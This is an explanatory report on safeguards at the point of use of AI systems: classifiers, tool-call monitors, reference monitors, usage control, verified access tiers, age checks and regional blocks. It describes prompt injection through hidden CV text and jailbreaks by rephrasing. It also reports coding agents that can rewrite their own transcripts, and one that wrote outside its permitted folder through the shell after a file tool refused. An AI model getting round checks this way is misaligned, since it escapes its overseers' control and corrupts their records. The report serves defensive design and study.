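# Safeguards at the point of use of AI systems: access limits, live checks on inputs and outputs, and human intervention

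## The points at which a request to an AI system can be checked

Safeguards at the point of use are controls that act when a person or program sends an AI system a request and receives an answer or an action. They include rules about who may use which model and automatic checks on prompts, responses and actions. They also include ways for a person to approve an action, stop the system or take over from it.

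Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, called a token. An agent is a system in which the model also uses tools to act, for instance by running commands or sending messages. Up to four parties can install safeguards: the model provider, which runs the model; the application builder, which writes the software that calls it; the employer, which buys that software for its staff; and the user, who types the request.

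Suppose a recruiter asks an AI hiring assistant to read forty CVs in a shared folder and email interview invitations to the five best candidates.

### Four sources of harm

The recruiter may be malicious and want the applicants' home addresses for a fraud, or may be honest but point the assistant at the wrong folder by mistake. The model may make an error and invite someone who lacks a licence the job requires. One of the CVs may contain hostile text that its author put there to steer the model.

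A malicious user whose request is refused may try a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that models trained to refuse a harmful request may still comply when the user rephrases it, splits it into steps or puts it in another context.

Hostile content works by prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that the model reads are meant to divert it from the user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The attacker has no account and never uses the system directly, so verifying the recruiter's identity does not stop the attack. Scanning CVs for hidden text is a separate check, and it would not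 catch a recruiter's mistake, such as picking the wrong folder.

### From login to log

**Account check.** At login the application has the recruiter's identity, role and perhaps past usage, but no request yet. Refusing access at this point blocks everything the recruiter might ask, harmful or not. The employer decides which staff get accounts and the builder's software enforces the decision, while the provider deals mainly with the builder's account. OpenAI tells developers that it sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. Because the whole organisation loses access, a few reckless users can leave everyone else without the service.

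**Prompt screening.** Next, a safety classifier (an automatic system, usually a smaller model, that labels text as allowed or not) can check the prompt before an answer is generated. It has only the recruiter's words, and possibly the earlier conversation, to go on. Blocking the prompt at this point prevents the answer and saves the computation needed to generate it. Google's *Controls*, a catalogue of AI safeguards, assigns this screening both to the companies that create models and to those that use them. A builder's version can be simple. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for a developers' toolkit, describes running a function that the builder chooses on each prompt, for example to remove personal data or turn away off-topic questions.

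**Generation.** While the model is writing, a check can read the unfinished answer. A provider can also use a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers used to produce each token. A builder who rents the model normally sees only its text and so cannot use a probe. A check during generation can cut an answer short, but it cannot take back words the user has already read or heard. OpenAI describes a system for its GPT-Live voice models that monitors the conversation as it happens and can interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

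In response screening, a classifier can judge the complete answer together with the prompt that produced it. The provider or the builder can still withhold the whole answer at this point, but only if the application has not been displaying it line by line. Users therefore have to wait longer before they see any of the answer.

**Tool action.** The hiring assistant has to open files and send email, and each step is another chance to intervene. Microsoft's Foundry platform supports checks at four points: the user's input, an agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The hostile CV arrives in the tool's response, whereas prompt screening checked only the recruiter's harmless sentence.

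A check on the proposed call can examine the exact recipients and wording, and for an email it is the last check that can prevent the harm. *Kairos* (2026), a design for an agent monitor, distinguishes changes to stored data, which a system can stage and later discard, from effects on outside parties, which are irreversible once sent. Permission for one step also may not cover the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that access to a document does not include authority to transmit it. The builder and the employer usually set these limits, and the user may take part through a permission prompt, which asks them to approve one action before the agent carries it out.

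**Human review.** Some flagged cases go to a person, who may work for the provider or the employer. The Frontier Model Forum cites Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where authorised employees assess flagged content that the automatic classifier could not classify with enough confidence. A reviewer can weigh context that a classifier handles badly, but review is slow, and a stranger may read the recruiter's correspondence. Review prevents the harm only if the system holds the request until the reviewer decides. Otherwise, the reviewer decides what the account may do next.

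A **log** of prompts, answers and actions can reveal patterns over time that no single check would catch. OpenAI says that, for its GPT-5.6 models, automated systems look across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be clear from any single moment. Employers can do something similar with tools Microsoft sells for auditing prompts and responses. However, a log can't undo an action that has already happened, such as sending an email. It is also unreliable if it isn't protected from tampering. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, could rewrite their own transcripts when running in their least restrictive permission mode.

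*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which helps to sort these stages. Control means operational measures that act before or during use to prevent a failure. Oversight means reviewing what has already happened to detect failures, remedy them or change incentives. A company that reads the hiring assistant's logs every Friday has oversight of it, but little control over its emails if nothing checks them before they are sent.

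### Why enforcement sits outside the model

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a user who gets a refusal may not be able to tell whether the model or an outside check produced it. Trained behaviour is part of the model in every application that uses it, whereas an outside check belongs to one installation, and the operator can adjust or replace it without retraining the main model. OpenAI runs its published safety evaluations on the model without system-level safeguards, so the scores measure only trained behaviour, and a finished product may be better protected.

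Trained refusals reduce the load on every later check, but designers cannot rely on them as a boundary. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens, can undo the refusals. A more basic reason, according to David C, is that a language model has only a sequence of tokens to continue, whereas a database engine distinguishes instructions from data and programmers can enforce the separation. If the builder's instructions limit the assistant to five invitations, the model receives that rule in the same stream as the hidden text in the CV, and it may follow the hidden text instead. Mail software that rejects the sixth message works whatever the model outputs. David C therefore advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code with fixed rules, that limit what the system can do.

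*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) turns this reasoning into a proof. Its monitor intercepts each effect that an agent proposes and allows or denies it under a written contract. The resulting sequence of effects satisfies the contract however the model behaves, provided that every effect passes through the monitor and the monitor identifies each one correctly.

### The reference monitor

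The idea of such a monitor dates back at least to 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and asked a panel how to stop a malicious user from reaching material above their clearance. Commercial systems offered little help because their designers had assumed that violations would be accidental. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. One can picture the list as a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write".

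Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that it always be invoked, and that it be small enough for someone to assure that its analysis and tests are complete. The third condition is the most demanding. Anderson judged that one commercial operating system of the day, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet it. He also did not accept a failed break-in as a substitute for verification, because he held that a system's security is still unknown when a team of expert attackers finds no flaw.

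Li and colleagues applied the three conditions to current defences for agents. Rules written into the prompt met none of them. Checks outside the model did better, but their experiments show how easily the "always invoked" condition fails in practice. In Gemini CLI, another coding agent, the file-writing tool refused to write outside the working folder. In all five runs with a live model, the model wrote the file outside the folder anyway through the general command shell, in four cases after the file tool had refused. This happened without any attack on the system, because the check covered only one of the two tools the agent could use to write files.

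A learned classifier can meet the condition of always being invoked, because an engineer can route all traffic through it. It can be made only partly tamper-proof. The operator can keep the classifier's files out of the agent's reach, but its input still includes text written by the party it is judging. Li and colleagues found this in the model-based monitors of both Claude Code and Codex CLI, and the Codex reviewer also received the agent's own justification for the action. They did not try to craft text that would fool either monitor, so they have not shown that this weakness leads to failures.

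Classifiers cannot meet the condition of being small enough to verify. Google's ShieldGemma classifiers, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among current examples, have between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. No one can trace the behaviour of 27 billion parameters case by case. A linear probe is tiny by comparison, but its output depends on activations from the large model it monitors. Verification would also require a full specification of "harmful", which nobody has written. An operator can prove that a five-message limit holds, but can only estimate how often a classifier is wrong.

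### Counting a check's mistakes

Suppose a check receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and blocks every request it flags. The numbers are invented.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check blocks, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly, here 189 out of 10,000, or 1.89%. Although the check blocks only 1% of harmless items, more than half of the items it blocks are harmless (99 out of 189).

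An operator can measure the flag rate directly from live traffic. Measuring the false positive rate and the miss rate requires someone to establish which requests were harmful, and misses are the hardest to find because they look like everything else that passed. Published tests often report only one of these two rates. When Li and colleagues sent harmless actions to the two monitors, the Codex reviewer approved all 30 and Claude Code's monitor approved 14 of 15, refusing one operation on a test file as destructive. These results give a rough false positive rate from a very small sample, but no miss rate, because the test included no harmful actions.

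Better engineering can reduce how often a monitor refuses legitimate work and how often it releases attacks, but it is unlikely to bring both rates to zero. Whether an action is legitimate often depends on what the user intended and where the information came from. *Kairos* observes that a monitor cannot specify the user's intent in advance and can only approximate the information's source. A monitor that can only approve or refuse an action has to err towards refusing legitimate work or towards releasing attacks.

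### Usage control

A monitor can apply its list correctly and still be wrong because the list is out of date. Suppose the recruiter approves five invitations at nine o'clock, the company cancels the vacancy at ten, and the assistant sends the emails at eleven. The approval was valid at nine but out of date by eleven.

Classic access control decides before access begins and then lets the access continue without further checks. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed a broader scheme, usage control, in which the system can re-evaluate permission while the use is going on and revoke it midway. Their decisions draw on three kinds of test:

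- Authorisations depend on attributes of the user and the resource, such as the recruiter's role and the confidentiality label on the folder.
- Obligations are things the user must do, such as confirming the list of names.
- Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

The system can apply each test before use, during use, or both. Use may also change attributes. For example, a recruiter allowed five invitations has four left after sending the first, and the next decision has to account for that.

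In 2004 Park and Sandhu described ongoing authorisation as rarely implemented, but agents have made it a pressing need. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) calls usage control the closest precedent for what agents need, and names two facts its inventors did not face: the agent chooses its own operations, and their effects occur in other people's systems. Zhou and Zhang list what can then go wrong. A second agent, given part of the task, may carry on after the first has changed its plan. A stored copy of a record may remain after the right to read it has ended, and a retry may repeat an action that had already succeeded. Checking only the call that started the work catches none of these problems. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would go further and have the system keep reassessing how much freedom of action the current evidence justifies,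 so that an agent could lose some of its powers partway through a task and keep the rest.

Neither the reference monitor nor usage control establishes who the user is. Anderson assumed that all users are positively identified at all times and left the method of identification outside the concept. Park and Sandhu allow anonymous use, for instance with prepaid credit, but every attribute in their scheme still has to come from a source the system can trust.

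## Verifying who the user is and granting access in tiers

A list of permissions is useful only if the system knows which ones apply to the person logging in. This matters little for most requests, because a provider can judge them by their content. It matters much more for dual-use work, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". An engineer who wants to repair the flaws and an attacker who wants to exploit them could both type this, and the correct answer may be the same for both.

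Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developing the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. Because of this overlap, someone who wants a weapon can pass off the work as ordinary research. Asking users for a fuller explanation in the prompt doesn't help much, because a liar can write one as easily as an honest researcher.

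Identity verification means checking that a person or organisation is who it says it is before granting access. It gives the provider evidence from outside the conversation. It cannot reveal what a user intends, but it changes how likely a request is to come from someone who means harm. Suppose, in an invented example, that 20 of every 1,000 unverified people who ask for a working attack on some piece of software mean harm, compared with one of every 1,000 verified professionals. Refusing 1,000 unverified people would stop 20 attackers and turn away 980 honest users, while refusing 1,000 verified professionals would stop one attacker and turn away 999 honest users. A provider can reasonably refuse the first group and help the second even though their requests are identical. With verified users, the provider also knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

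Several providers now assign verified users to access tiers that determine which models or capabilities they can use. The schemes for cybersecurity are the most developed.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for security work. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and it ran automatic classifiers to detect signs of suspicious activity. OpenAI warned that these measures could interfere with legitimate security work while it was still calibrating them. The pilot was meant to reduce that interference for defenders based on who they were. Teams that needed an even more capable or permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

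Trusted users still had to follow the same OpenAI usage policies as everyone else, which banned stealing data, making or deploying malware (malicious software), and destructive or unauthorised testing. Trusted status instead affected how the system treated ambiguous work.

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialised model, to verified defenders on 30 April, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). From then on, a user's status could determine which model they could use as well as how the safeguards applied to them. OpenAI released further cybersecurity models in June and August, and a fourth, GPT-6 Cyber, in November.

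By November, OpenAI was offering trusted professionals two levels of access through a programme called Daybreak, according to the Fortune report *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red supports simulated attacks and building tools for red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of approved Red customers and said the other Red customers would get it over the following weeks. Through Blue, OpenAI was widening early tests of its general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, to more organisations and individual researchers.

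GPT-6 Cyber differs from Astra in its training. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to be better at specialised security tasks and to refuse fewer tasks that are useful to both attackers and defenders. A malicious user with access to the model would therefore be dangerous even if every external check were working, because the refusals that normally back up those checks are weaker.

Shao reports that in OpenAI's own tests, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits (attacks that make use of a flaw) for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. The Linux exploits could let someone with an ordinary local account take full control of the machine. Such a list would help defenders start patching the flaws, but it would also help attackers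 exploit them.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in mid-April 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber. The programme began with one level of access and has had three since October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms of each. Nobody needs approval to review code, patch known issues or triage security alerts. The programme is for people whose work the safeguards keep blocking, such as penetration testers, who try to break into systems with permission.

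| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, development of exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
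| What to show | Identity and a description of the work | Identity, plus evidence of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The standard of proof rises steeply after the first tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Otherwise, Anthropic relies largely on applicants' own descriptions of their security work and their attestations that their accounts have certain protections.

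For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence it can check. An established testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation from CREST, an industry body for security testers, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with no such credential has to show several things together:

- a business registration at least a year old
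- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certified staff, public evidence of its work, or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers a public register or an issuer's page to evidence the applicant has produced, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

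These documents are good evidence that a firm exists and has done this kind of work before, but weaker evidence about its next job, because a reviewer cannot tell from a certificate whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test. For in-house teams, Anthropic relies on the applicant's confirmation.

Some prohibitions apply to every member, even in the highest tier. Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request with a stated malicious intent. The programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester who asks about virology gets the same treatment as any other user. Anthropic warns members that the safeguards may still block work their tier allows.

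Approval covers security work on the organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. Work for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff operate the model and hand over only finished work they have reviewed. It also considers defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Such products would largely defeat the identity check, because an unverified customer could send requests through a verified firm.

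### One model, two sets of safeguards

Mythos is Anthropic's most capable class of model for cybersecurity and biology research, and access to it has always been restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Mythos is offered to verified users, who therefore get looser checks on a model that others can already use for other purposes.

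Outside the risky areas, the tighter checks seem to make little difference to ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic gives only the Mythos score for its cybersecurity and protein-design tests, where one would expect a much larger gap.

Access to Mythos has widened over the year. Anthropic's early partners got access through Project Glasswing, which at one point added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Mythos 5 was open only to a small group of vetted partners. Since October, every tier of the Cyber Verification Program has included Mythos models, so an independent bug hunter on a paid plan can now apply for access. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) moves existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access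 without a new review for current models.

Google has a similar programme called Fairwind. According to Shao, it gives vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most advanced models, without its cyber guardrails. Google had previously emphasised a lightweight, low-cost model for repeatedly scanning large codebases.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards than the standard ones. The need for it was clear by August. Anthropic was still diverting Fable 5 requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and it acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable for their research.

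OpenAI's programme for biologists is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI weighs each institution's biosafety and security controls and intended use before admitting it. Members get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. A biologist working alone usually lacks the safety committee and locked laboratory that an institution can show as evidence of its controls. Security research requires only a computer, which may be one reason it has been easier to admit individuals to the cyber programmes.

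### Data retention and privacy

Verified users get looser checks in advance in exchange for closer observation afterwards. Anthropic requires participants in its cyber programme, except some organisations, to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. By default, participants must also let Anthropic staff review what the automatic systems flag.

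This is a bigger sacrifice for security teams than for most customers. Their prompts may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in their own systems, and a thief who obtained the stored conversations could use them to break in. For such reasons, some businesses buy AI services with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and responses after processing them.

Anthropic has changed its rules for customers with zero data retention several times. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, listed these customers as ineligible and referred them to a sales representative. In another early version of the rules, Anthropic suggested that they set up a separate workspace with retention switched on, which limited the stored material to the security work. Under the current rules, organisations that already hold a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models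 can keep zero retention throughout the programme, for internal use only.

Anthropic plans to offer a more general solution called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Eligible customers will store their prompts and responses in cloud infrastructure they control, and Anthropic will run its automatic monitoring there. Anthropic would then no longer hold a store of secrets for attackers to target, but its software would still read everything.

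Until that system is ready, a company with a retention exemption may be observed less than a hobbyist who hunts for bugs on a personal plan. Many companies use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support human review of flagged material, so Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who have this exemption.

### Stolen and lent accounts

Verification makes an account more valuable to a thief. An attacker who would fail the evidence test for Red Team Access may find it easier to steal the login of someone who passed.

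The account controls that applicants attest to are meant to reduce this risk. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password, and API keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a login, and anyone who copies it can use it. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require a form of authentication that a fake login page cannot capture. Red Team applicants must also have company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. For Specialized Access they need malware protection on managed devices as well.

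Lending is a harder problem, because the owner helps the borrower. Anthropic limits the number of seats in the two higher tiers and lets an organisation add only members of the team it named in its application. In the developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within it. This is an example of what Park and Sandhu called ongoing authorisation, in which the system keeps checking a condition after it has granted permission.

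Lower tiers offer less control over who gets access. On Anthropic's Team plan, every user in the organisation gets Defense Access, and the administrator cannot limit it to the security staff. A company that wants to do so needs a different plan.

Anthropic's guide to the programme sets no fixed term for an approval. The company reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. An expiry date would make members prove periodically that they still do the work they described, but everyone would have to apply more often. Without one, the provider depends on its monitoring to notice that a member has changed.

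### Waiting, exclusion and who decides

How long an applicant waits depends mostly on the tier. AppSec Santa reports that in the early programme, Claude blocked one researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon. The current target is two days for Defense Access. For Red Team Access it is two weeks, but Anthropic says reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Members who use Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait roughly another five business days after approval.

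These are targets, and Anthropic's guide gives no counts of approvals or refusals. Two of the programme's rules reduce the effect of the delay. Incident response falls under Defense Access, so a company dealing with a break-in does not have to wait for the slower review. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can also use it while Anthropic considers the higher one.

Independent researchers face a firmer limit because individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw exists but not the full range of exploit development. A freelance penetration tester who wants more has to apply as a firm, which needs either a recognised credential in its own name or a year's registration and a second certified tester. The rule is defensible if organisations are easier to hold to account, but it screens for size as much as for honesty, and a skilled person working alone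 may be no more dangerous than a small company that qualifies.

An organisation's location can also affect whether it gets access. Anthropic may turn an organisation away because of the legal and regulatory environment it operates in, or because of the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or compels the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign operator of an interbank payment system may need US officials to take part in deciding whether it can test its own defences with Claude.

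Approved foreign users can also lose access when American policy changes. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the government approved. The controls also affected Fable 5, which was generally available. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* describes the company preparing to restore global access to it once the controls were lifted. In response to the charge of exclusion, Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders as widely as it responsibly can and is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible at home and abroad.

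Some security researchers object to the whole arrangement. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares it to the checks that banks run on their customers, in which the bank defines normal activity and applies extra scrutiny to anyone who departs from it. The essay leaves open whether Anthropic is acting out of genuine concern or to protect itself from liability for future breaches. A firm worried mainly about liability would have reason to refuse a legitimate but obscure applicant, since a refusal is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

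The AI schemes are weaker than banks' customer checks in that they have less outside oversight. Banks check customers under laws and are supervised by regulators, whereas Anthropic writes its own criteria, judges the applications and decides when to withdraw access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The US government acts as an outside judge in the top tier, but it has its own interests in who can attack and defend critical systems.

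The providers' best argument for controlling access is that the alternatives would leave defenders worse off. Releasing a company's strongest security model to everyone would give it to attackers the same day, while releasing it to no one would leave defenders with weaker tools. OpenAI added in February that other providers would soon make many capable models widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It concluded that defenders should have its best models first. If so, the tiers can only give defenders a head start, since an attacker whom OpenAI turns away may later find a comparable model elsewhere. The value of the head start depends on how many defenders the providers approve in time to find and fix flaws in their systems, so a slow or narrow review weakens the case for having one.

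## Limiting use by age, location and volume

Professionals who want a special access tier expect to apply and wait, but ordinary users sign up in a minute or two, often with only an email address, and few would accept a background check. So providers limit ordinary users in other ways, most often by age, country and number of requests per person. Providers can rarely observe any of these directly.

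### How a service can establish age

The simplest way to check age is to ask users for their date of birth when they sign up. This takes seconds, but the service does not verify the answer, so a twelve-year-old can get past it by entering an earlier year.

A service can also estimate age from behaviour, such as when and how someone uses an account. This requires nothing extra from the user, but the service has to analyse people's habits, and there is very little data on a new account.

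Face estimation software guesses a person's age from a selfie without identifying them. The US standards institute NIST reported in 2024 that the best algorithm it had tested on a set of visa photographs was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years a decade earlier. When the age limit is 18, an error of that size rarely matters for a nine-year-old but matters a great deal for someone who is 17 or 19. A service that has to keep out under-18s can allow for the error by accepting only faces that look, say, 23 or older and asking everyone else for a document that proves their age. This lets fewer minors through but requires more young adults to show a document.

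An identity document gives an exact date of birth, but the service still has to check that the document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it, usually by comparing the photo with a live selfie. Users have to reveal their name and face just to prove their age, and adults without a valid document can't pass the check.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses all four methods for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model, launched on consumer plans in January, that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use over time. It may also use the general topics of conversation, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

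The age estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for a year may be switched to teen mode. OpenAI applies the teen protections when the estimate is uncertain or the model has too little information.

In August OpenAI turned those protections into a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users presumed to be minors keep their accounts but lose sexual, romantic and violent role play, and they see less graphic violence and less material that promotes extreme dieting or risky viral challenges. ChatGPT is not supposed to use romantic language with them or imply that it has feelings. If they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework, it can redirect them to a step-by-step study mode, which might annoy an adult university student misclassified as a minor. *ChatGPT teen safety*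 (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI is also cutting practical information about weapons for under-18s. Teen accounts show no advertisements.

An adult the model has moved into teen mode gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, runs the check. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and users may cover the ID number before uploading the image. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. If the user turns out to be an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

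Users can therefore accept either continuing analysis of their habits or a single check by another company, and they lose some privacy either way. OpenAI offers voluntary verification only on some accounts, so not everyone has this choice. In *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's*, the trade publication Biometric Update also objects that OpenAI calls the check "fast" and "simple" but avoids plain labels such as "biometrics" or "facial recognition".

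Mistaking a minor for an adult is the more dangerous error. OpenAI's system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean 12 million errors. How much this matters depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI had planned an "Adult Mode" with erotic text chats, which its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed, partly because they expected minors to find a way in. In March 2026 the company postponed the launch indefinitely, citing internal concerns and technical problems among its reasons.

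Age detection can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was tagging some adults as teenagers, and that these adults resented having to give up privacy to correct the mistake. Even a low error rate would affect many people. If a hypothetical service with 500 million adult users misjudged 1% of them, five million would have to prove their age.

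Appeals correct only the errors that put adults in teen mode, because a fifteen-year-old who gets the adult version has every reason not to report it. OpenAI defaults to teen mode when it is unsure of a user's age, so more of the errors affect adults, who have a reason to appeal. That is probably the right choice, though it means that more adults have to show their faces to Persona, an identity-verification company.

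### Restricting minors or excluding them

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, and until then it capped their chats at two hours a day. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company said it would identify minors with its own age-estimation model and checks by outside companies, including Persona.

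A company that excludes teenagers doesn't have to make every open-ended reply suitable for them. It still has to work out which users are teenagers, and mistaking an adult for one becomes more serious, because the adult loses access to the main product instead of a few topics.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues for restricting teenagers' use of AI instead of barring them from it. It compares keeping teenagers away from AI to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a single week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. That figure shows that most teenage users get something useful from the product, but not how many also come to harm. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping teenage users.

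The argument also depends on whether the restrictions work. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, before and after the August launch. Some guardrails held, but protections against doing children's homework for them failed, and in several test conversations parents received no alert about a child in crisis. Fowler wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it has fixed these faults. That would protect the teenagers whom the age model classifies correctly, but those it classifies as adults would keep using the adult version.

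### Legal duties

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services that carry pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks since July 2025, and the duty also covers AI tools that can generate it. Ofcom, the regulator, does not accept a declared date of birth as highly effective. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Under SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. The law does not require operators to find out anyone's age. A company that never checks ages may therefore have fewer duties to its young users than one that uses a model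 to estimate them, because the latter would have trouble denying that it knew.

Since October 2025, Italy has required children under 14 to have parental consent to use AI systems. A model that sorts accounts into under and over 18 can't identify which users are under 14.

### Regional blocks

Providers also refuse service to whole countries for legal, security or commercial reasons. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

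Providers usually check a user's location by the network address a request comes from. Databases match ranges of addresses to countries, and the provider refuses requests from addresses in blocked countries. Users can get around this check with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through a computer somewhere else, so that the provider sees only that computer's address. Many people use VPNs for work or privacy, so a provider that refused all VPN traffic would also block many permitted customers.

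Payment details add a second kind of evidence of a user's location, because a bank card has an issuing country and a billing address. They don't help with free accounts, and a reseller can pay with its own card on behalf of customers anywhere.

Ownership rules apply to companies that operate in a permitted country but have a parent in a blocked one. Since September 2025, Anthropic has excluded any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region such as China, wherever the subsidiary operates. To enforce this, the provider has to trace ownership through company registers, some of which do not name the final owner. The rule does not apply to individuals who sign up with a personal email address.

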